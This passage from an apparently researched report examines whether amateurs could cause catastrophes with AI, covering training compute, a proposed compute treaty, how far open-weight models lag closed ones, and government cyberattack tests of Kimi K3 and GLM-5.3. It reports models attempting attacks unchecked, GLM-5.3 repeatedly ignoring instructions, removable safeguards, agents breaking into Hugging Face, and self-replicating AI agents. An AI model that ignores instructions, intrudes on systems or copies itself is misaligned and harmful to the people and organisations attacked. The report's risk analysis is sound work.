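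The biggest gain in that session came from halving the size of each batch of text. Smaller batches allow more changes to the parameters in five minutes, so this may help only in very short runs. adlrocha notes that the results suit the card the agent used. The agent also found that the people who wrote the code had left one part of the model without a standard technique for keeping parameters small. Fixing that kind of oversight seems more likely to help in other runs.

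Karpathy tested whether such finds carry over to a larger model. He took about 20 improvements that the agent had made to a model with 12 layers and applied them to one with 24, which made training about 11% more efficient. The larger model only competes with GPT-2, so the increase in size was small compared with the gap that remains to frontier models. There seems to be no public example yet of a frontier model that uses an idea an agent found on one graphics card.

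In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), Karpathy says he expects the large laboratories to use a swarm of agents that tune small models and move the best ideas to larger and larger ones, which he calls "just engineering". If he is right, the hobbyist's agent will be competing with thousands of others whose owners can afford to test the results at full size.

### A brain in a box in a basement

All of this assumes that dangerous AI will be a bigger or better version of today's language models. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revives an older scenario in which it isn't. A decade or two ago, many people who worried about AI imagined a small team building a program that went from unimpressive to superintelligent (far more capable than any human) within days, weeks or months. This "brain in a box in a basement" would need very little hardware.

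Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, still takes seriously the idea that someone could train dangerous AI on a home computer, though huge data centres have made it look dated. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) discusses his view that language models will plateau. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns more like a brain, to go further.

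The human brain is the best evidence that efficient learning is possible. Estimates of how many operations a second would match it differ by factors of thousands, but 10^15 is a common middle guess. Twenty years of learning at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations. The home card would need 200 years, but a small company could rent the computing for about $1.3 million and stay far below the European threshold. If the brain's figure is ten times lower, the card would need 20 years and the rental would cost $130,000.

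Evolution may have done much of the brain's training before birth, in which case the calculation leaves out most of the computation. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to store much of what an adult knows. I think a better objection is that the first version of a new method is rarely efficient. Its inventors would need many failed experiments, and large companies could copy a promising result and fund the remaining work. That would make someone less likely to take the final step at home, though a company might not notice in time if progress took only weeks.

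Nobody has found such a method yet, which is some reason to doubt that one exists, but people could have said the same about language models in 2010. The only evidence is one working example, which nobody knows how to build. Still, it shows that the need for huge amounts of compute comes from present methods. Legal compute thresholds would not cover a method that needed far less.

### Small models that are cheap to run

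Some researchers think regulators already pay too little attention to small models. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri used test scores from more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to score 35% on a group of tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also used real cases to estimate the computing power needed for various kinds of fraud and disinformation, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them.

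Puri admits that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for such campaigns. Most of these harms also fall well short of a catastrophe as defined here. The paper is more useful for its argument about regulation, that lowering the compute limits enough to stop such uses would also stop ordinary research and business, because a typical scientific project needs more computing than any of the campaigns Puri studied.

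The paper is about running models, not training them. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on a gaming card, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, or about 200 years on that card. Small models are also often trained on the output of large ones. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by GPT-3.5. The price of running a model is also a poor guide to the cost of training one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, but somebody still has to pay for the original training.

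### A treaty to keep the barrier in place

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop governments and companies from building it. It has four main numerical limits:

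| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict enough that they would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Apart from Scher and colleagues' proposal, those with figures would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

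The rules are meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would reach that much computing power by accident with old gaming consoles. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level of training that requires approval and about two years to reach the level that is banned. The single gaming card would need about three years to reach the approval level.

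The treaty's limits on research would affect hobbyists more. Countries would have to prohibit work that significantly advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduces the computing needed to train it, and ban anyone from funding, teaching or publishing such work. An international body would decide which research is prohibited. A new optimizer might well be included, even if its inventor had tested it only in tiny runs that needed no permission.

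Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that the limits on computing would not last without such restrictions. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about five years the home card will be able to train in one year an AI that takes 10^24 operations to train today. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues call this morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible.

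Enforcement would depend partly on knowing who the researchers are. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would probably work better with company employees than with hobbyists, because no government would have had a reason to put someone like Larry Dial on a list before the speedrun.

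The proposal admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. People who think extinction is very unlikely will also find a ban on publishing research far out of proportion to the risk. However, a government that shares some of MIRI's worries might want to keep the option of adopting stricter rules later.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that this option may disappear. Chips could spread too widely to track, new methods could make the thresholds useless, or a company could release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. If one consumer card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling computing power would probably no longer work. Barnett does not predict when that might happen and says there may be no clear warning. One proposed precaution is to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent instead, so the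 hardware stays in large data centres where governments can find it.

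## What changes when a strong AI model can be downloaded?

Limits on chips and training runs do little about a model that somebody has already published, because the developer has paid for the training and everyone else has to pay only to run it.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. It takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the computer makes a prediction but doesn't have to work out how to improve it. Training also covers trillions of tokens, while an answer has only hundreds or thousands. For the 7-billion-parameter model that a home card would need 200 years to train, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly 45 billion times fewer than training. The card could do that arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but in practice the answer takes several seconds because the card has to read the parameters from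 its memory again for every token.

Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Training the same model further on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or a little over an hour on the card. Updating every parameter would need more memory than the card has, so hobbyists usually train a small set of extra parameters and leave the original ones unchanged.

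Companies do this further training on a much larger scale, and it can improve a model a great deal. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training" in its model GLM-5.3, with the same base model as the previous version. This presumably cost far more than a hobbyist could spend. But whoever pays for such training doesn't have to repeat the original training, and hobbyists get the improvement for free when the developer publishes the model.

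### What fits on home hardware

Which models a home computer can run depends more on its memory than on its speed. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and, according to the research group Epoch AI, costs less than $2,500. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 22 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 44 gigabytes, too much for the card. Rounding every parameter to one of 16 values cuts this to four bits each, or about 11 gigabytes in total. The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate but leaves plenty of room on the card for the text it processes.

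Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is far too big to run at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 44 gaming graphics cards. The cards alone would cost about $110,000 and draw about 25 kilowatts.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. According to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the American model Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different 41 billion. To use less memory, an owner could keep most of the parameters on a disk, but each answer would take much longer.

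Few people would bother to run the model on their own hardware, since they can rent. Eighteen H100s have enough memory for Kimi K3 and cost about $54 an hour to rent, at $3 each. (The treaty that MIRI's researchers propose would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.) Paying a company that already runs the model is even easier. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3's successor (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a 1,000-token answer costs about a cent. Dubach used Kimi K3 without any special hardware by having a routing service send an existing coding tool's requests to it instead of the usual model, though it felt slow at first.

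A hosting company can watch for misuse and close an account, much as a DNA company can refuse an order. But if the model is open-weight, the customer can go to another host or rent machines and run the model there. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. The developer also can't withdraw the model after releasing it.

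The second premise of the reassurance, that people at home lack the scarce resource and can't get it, is therefore false for any ability that a published model already has. The compute barrier still delays amateurs, because the most capable models have not been published.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

Researchers measure the delay as the time between an open-weight model and the first closed model (one that stays on its developer's servers) that scored as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI made this comparison for models that fit on one gaming graphics card. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, contains no later update.

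For open-weight models of any size, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of that index, and AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

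| Open-weight models compared | Ability | Date and source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best that fit on one gaming card | General | August 2025, Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |
| Best of any size | General | May 2026, Edwards and Emberson | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | July 2026, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026, Lee and Barry | 6 to 7 months |
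| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026, Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | December 2026, Raschka | 177 days |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. A gaming card can only run models of about 30 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, so its owner has to wait longer for a comparably capable model. Cybersecurity is only one ability, and a developer may do better at others. Lee and Barry's figure also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag in cybersecurity may have changed since.

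The lag depends on the date it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. By Raschka's count, the original Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, about a hundred days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it in between, the lag would have grown to about 195 days and then dropped to 64. An average over several months, like Edwards and Emberson's, will therefore usually be longer than a figure from the day of a release.

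The choice of test can also change the answer. When K3.1 Pro appeared, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. Willison notes that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. On the index Raschka used, also from Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro only matched Fable 5.1. Tests also go out of date, because once every good model gets nearly all the questions right, a test can no longer show a gap between them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that in 2023 the field compared models on simple multiple-choice questions.

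All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer. The figures also describe the past: a lag of 93 days means that the best downloadable model is as good as a closed model from 93 days ago, but today's best closed model may not have a downloadable equal in another 93 days. Still, Raschka found that major open-weight models since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at launch, so a sudden change would be surprising.

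### Why benchmarks may flatter small models

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so these models may lag closed ones by more than 6 to 12 months in ordinary use. In its data, gpt-oss-20B scored 62% on a set of difficult science questions, as high as a closed model from 11 months earlier. It was 8 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. But GPT-4o, which was almost 15 months older, was the first closed model to do as well on a broad test of academic knowledge and on a website where people vote for the answer they prefer.

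This is roughly what one would expect from a model that can't store many facts but whose developer worked hard on its reasoning. The same isn't true of every small model, since Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model of similar size, was six to eight months behind on all four measures.

Large open-weight models may have a milder form of the same problem. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics and analysing data (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks and badly on open-ended ones. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. Eleven tasks from one organisation is a small sample, but nobody could have trained a model to do well on them.

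The consumer-card figure is now 16 months old and may no longer hold. If it still holds, a gaming card can now run a model as good as the best closed models from some point between December 2025 and June 2026. The exact point matters a lot for cybersecurity, because in April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in cyber capability, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

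### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July, just before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks on its own (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model starts with a known flaw and earns credit for each stage it completes toward a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

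| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10, for the best two |
| Flaws in V8 that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but ahead of the previous month's best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. The steps get harder, as TechInformed explains, so reaching step 17 takes less than half of the work. The counts are also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for accidents, 0 out of 41 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

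A low success rate would not stop someone who can try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI puts the cost of a full run of this test with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. On a real network, the first few failures might alert somebody, and the attacker would then lose the access needed to keep trying.

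The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. This replaces a good deal of expertise, though a lone user would still have to find a target and get that access. One such attack might badly harm a small firm or a clinic, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe as defined here. The test can't show whether a person could repeat the attack against thousands of organisations or carry it out against one that thousands depend on.

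The scores also exaggerate how much more the American models would help an amateur. The evaluators had switched off the protective systems around those models to measure their full ability, and an ordinary customer can't do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone who wanted help with a crime might therefore get more of it from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

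Better open-weight models soon followed. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on tests of GLM-5.3 by the security firm Irregular. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, so careless users as well as malicious ones could cause trouble with it.

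### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic tried to use it that way with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company decided that the model was too good at building attacks to release generally, and offered it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September this head start had ended. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. But Epoch's cybersecurity index also puts the two models close together, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some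 of these scores rest on few tests.

A five-month lag leaves plenty of time to look for software flaws but little time to get rid of them, because maintainers have to write and release a fix and then every user has to install it. If the whole process takes longer than the lag, attackers with a downloaded model can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

Fixing a flaw can even increase the risk of attack for a while. Firefox's code is public, so a security fix can be visible before users receive the version of the browser that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and it harmed nobody, but many hobbyists could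 afford $1,000. For flaws of this kind, open models' lag behind the frontier gives no protection, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Only getting updates to users sooner, or withholding the details of a fix until users have the update, would help.

Some organisations will always be slow to improve their defences. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic named Papadatos replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different organisations. A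 technology company with its own security team can start using an open-weight model the same day, and is much better placed than a hospital with old equipment that it can't switch off to update.

Governments have been slow to prepare as well. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) blamed the lack of preparation on infighting in Washington and industry confusion about how to measure the risk.

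The time would be enough only if defenders had early access to the strongest models, maintainers fixed flaws about as fast as AI finds them, and most users had automatic updates. Defenders also have to plan without knowing how long they have. In July AISI wrote that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April, and by September GLM-5.3 had come close to doing so.

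The same lag would be much less useful in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but the new American policy on DNA screening will need 11 months to take full effect, which is longer than any of the recent lags for the best open-weight models. Vaccines and new laws can take years. AISI points out that its tests cover only cybersecurity, so they can't show how far open-weight models lag in other fields.

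### Has anyone done serious harm with a downloaded model?

Individuals have done some harm with downloadable models. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using one, the image generator Stable Diffusion, to make sexual images of children. Such crimes can be terrible for their victims, but they are not catastrophes in the sense used here. There seems to be no public case of a lone amateur using an open-weight model to cause anything close to one.

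Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, takes the lack of disasters as evidence that many people exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people afraid of Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He even thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April.

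What people called "Black October" followed, with a rush of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it" and admits to not being a cybersecurity expert. Part of the case still seems sound. For instance, an attacker with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit the web page that carries it. The disclosures may also be mostly good news, since a flaw has to be known before anyone can fix it.

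The lack of reported harm in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence either way. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover an attack for months. It is also much harder to see who is misusing a downloaded model. Anthropic could describe five cases of worrying biological research because the people involved had used its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on rented machines, the developer would have had no record of it, and investigators could only have started from whatever harm resulted.

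## How could one small experiment do harm on a large scale?

If something a culprit releases keeps multiplying, it may do far more harm than the culprit did by hand. Guns and poisons can't multiply, and the harm from poison, like the harm from bombs, stays roughly in proportion to the material. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 chemical attacks, which killed 44 people and injured 996. The death toll is probably a little low, because it includes 7 deaths from the Tokyo subway attack and Transformer gives 14. Even so, at least 300 of the attacks killed nobody.

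### Things that copy themselves

An outbreak of an infectious disease can grow without any more work from the person who started it. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infections includes about a million people (2^20), and at five days a round that takes 100 days. If every ten infected people infect only five others, each first case leads to an average of one more in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), and the outbreak dies out. The most important factor is whether the average number of people each person infects is above or below one. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. Many also end at the start because the first person happens to infect nobody.

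*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks from professional laboratories between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community fell ill in 56 of them, and people died in 29. In 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown. Most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread further.

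In 1977, an influenza virus that had disappeared in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It caused mostly mild illness, partly because many older people were still immune to it. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950, so Dhawan and colleagues think a laboratory had stored it and accidentally released it. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* is more cautious and notes that nobody has confirmed this. If the virus did come from a laboratory, one mistake was enough to spread it worldwide. But the likely sources were research or vaccine institutes with a stored human virus, which few hobbyists could get.

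Software can spread much faster than any disease. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the computers it could infect within ten minutes. Then it ran out of targets, because only about 75,000 machines had the flaw it exploited, which Microsoft had published a fix for six months earlier.

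The closest example of a small experiment that went wrong on a large scale also comes from computing. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that was supposed to spread quietly. It copied itself too often and clogged several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Nobody died, and most of the machines were working again within days.

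An AI model normally spreads when people choose to download it. In principle, an AI agent that could break into computers and start new copies of itself would spread like a worm. For now, the size of the best models would limit its spread. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and could run on almost anything, whereas Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which few computers have. A smaller model could run on more computers but would be less capable.

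### Stopping it afterwards

| | Contagious organism | Worm | Published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for each round of infection | Seconds to hours | As fast as people download it |
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible, but a fix can close the flaw | Impossible |
| Detection | Usually after people fall ill | At once if it disrupts machines, perhaps months if it doesn't | Release is public, but misuse may be invisible |
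| Attribution | Often years | Days, years or never | Developer is known, but a misuser may not be |
| Defence | Vaccines, treatment, cleaner air, distance | Fixes, backups, disconnection | Depends on what the user attempts |

Speed alone is a poor guide to danger. The Slammer worm spread thousands of times faster than influenza, but an administrator could disconnect an infected machine, install the fix and restart it, which nobody can do with a sick person. If someone uses a published model in an attack, a software fix can protect the targets, but every copy of the model remains as capable as before.

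Attribution has been slow in biology even when governments were responsible. It was 13 years before a Russian president admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and according to Dhawan and colleagues, the laboratory explanation for the 1977 influenza wasn't widely accepted until 2009 or 2010. A long delay weakens deterrence because an attacker may expect never to be caught, but it makes no difference to people who cause accidents, since they weren't planning to do harm.

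Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that one reason defence is harder in biology is that a disease spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for a whole population very quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people on the scale that a disease could, and defenders might keep up if they invest enough. Keeping up also depends on how quickly organisations install fixes.

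The scientist Michael Nielsen similarly argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that new technology can create threats quickly, but societies often defend themselves only as fast as their institutions change. Fire safety is Nielsen's example of a defence that works. The United States spent more than $300 billion on it in 2014, on measures such as better materials, alarms and building rules, and made little effort to produce a safe match. Cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks could similarly protect against disease. These measures help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and they don't require anyone to decide which hobbyists to trust. But people have had thousands of years to learn about fire and might have only weeks to learn about a new disease.

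### Bostrom's easy nukes

A weapon can threaten everyone if enough people can make one, even if it doesn't copy itself. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

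Szilard would have had trouble keeping the method secret. He could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and they would eventually have found it themselves. Once it was out, governments could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. None of these people could have ended civilisation alone, but there would have been hundreds of them.

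The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom thinks that in a large enough population, someone will do almost any possible act, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. The first attack would also give others the idea.

The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines five fairly skilled people needing a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could spend the year making an organism that would kill billions after a single release, only one group would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Because the organism copies itself, it could cause a catastrophe even if nearly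 everyone who tried to make it failed.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. The threshold for a catastrophe in this report is far lower, at many thousands of deaths. A technology could therefore be far too weak to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense and still prove the reassurance about amateurs wrong.

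Some of Bostrom's proposed precautions, such as licensing home biology and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, would affect hobbyists directly. Protecting against every possible easily made weapon would require real-time surveillance of nearly everyone. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objecting that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of so much government power.

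### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

*Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for much the same idea, defining them as technologies that threaten civilisation and that an individual with the right knowledge could make easily. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build something that would destroy the world. The answer depends on physics, chemistry and biology, and would be the same if nobody had ever built a computer. Whether an AI system could discover such a recipe is a separate question.

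Nielsen can hope for four things, any one of which would be enough to prevent a catastrophe: no such recipe exists, AI can't find it, safeguards keep people from learning it, or nobody who learns it is willing and able to use it. Nielsen doubts all four. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%, which is alarmingly high for the end of civilisation.

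We can't easily rule out recipes for catastrophe by observing the world around us. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and someone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen adds that whether a recipe works may depend on accidents of history. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another that is already immune. Older people, for example, were partly immune to the influenza of 1977.

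Neither writer shows that an easy weapon of this kind exists. Bostrom calls it an open question. Nielsen thinks it very likely that advanced AI would find one, but admits that people's views on this rest largely on intuition and that the arguments on both sides are weak. A convincing example would be dangerous to publish. Nielsen now prefers to treat the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. This suits the question about amateurs better, because a world can be safe from one person but not from five, or can become unsafe within ten years.

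Both arguments also assume that some of the few people who want mass destruction would be able to cause it. If nukes were easy to make, this would be certain, because everyone would be able. With anything harder, what matters is how many people are both willing and able, and we can't learn that number from a thought experiment.

Hanson also doubts that the world is moving in the direction Bostrom fears, because he has never seen data showing that small groups become more destructive over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg likewise found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do. By one index, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the nuclear weapon needs a large team. A reader replied that thieves don't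 pay what a weapon cost to build. People who download an AI model don't pay what it cost to build either. The lack of a trend is evidence about guns and bombs, but it would give little warning of the first weapon that copied itself.

### A model with invented numbers

Simple multiplication shows how the overlap matters:

expected events a year = capable people × share who try in a year × chance of success

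Suppose that a million people could attempt to cause a catastrophe, that one in a million of them tries in a given year, and that 1% of attempts succeed. There would then be one catastrophe a century on average. These numbers are invented, and the true values could be thousands of times larger or smaller.

| Case | Events a year | Average wait | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
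| Starting numbers | 0.01 | 100 years | 39% |
| Success 1.4 times as likely | 0.014 | 71 years | 50% |
| Ten times as many capable people | 0.1 | 10 years | 99% |

The second row uses the Active Site trial's uncertain estimate that AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely. AI could help more with an attempt that has several stages. If it made success at each of five stages 1.4 times as likely, the whole attempt would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. But a tool that helped with four stages and not the fifth might make no difference.

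*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a simpler model of this kind. John Sotos, a physician, multiplies the number of people or groups able to end civilisation by the yearly chance that each does so. To estimate the first number, he counted scientists who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation with a yearly chance of one in a million each. With 180,000 capable people, this gives civilisation an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If an attack costs $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families can afford one, and that period rises to 251 years.

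The gap between 3.8 and 251 years comes entirely from a guess about who is capable. Sotos imagined a technique that nobody has described, and assumed that all 180,000 scientists could use it and that it would never fail. If no such technique exists, the number of capable people is zero and civilisation is safe from it. The equation is useful for showing that this number matters, but it can't be used to calculate the number.

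### When skill and intent go together, or don't

The right share to multiply by is the share of *capable* people who try, which may be very different from the share of all people who do. Amodei suspects that ability and the wish to kill are negatively correlated, because someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. He fears that AI will break this correlation.

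Suppose one in ten million skilled people tries each year, a tenth of the general public's rate. If 1% of attempts succeed, the million capable people cause 0.001 events a year. Now suppose AI makes nine million ordinary people capable, and they try at the public's rate of one in a million, also with 1% success. They add 0.09 events a year, so a tenfold increase in capable people raises the danger 91-fold. If the newcomers are still clumsy and succeed only 0.1% of the time, the danger grows tenfold.

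The correlation could also run the other way, since some people may acquire the skill in order to do harm. In the starting example, a million people make one attempt a year between them. One determined person who tries every year, with the same 1% chance of success, would double the total. Sotos makes a more extreme version of this point, that if one person is certain to act and certain to succeed, everybody else's good intentions make no difference.

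Amodei's favourite objection to these fears is that violent people may not choose biology even if AI makes it easy. An attack might infect the attacker, would take months of patience and could not be aimed at particular victims. He finds this plausible but calls it flimsy protection, because motives can change and some terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, are patient enough to prepare for a long time.

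### What the record can rule out

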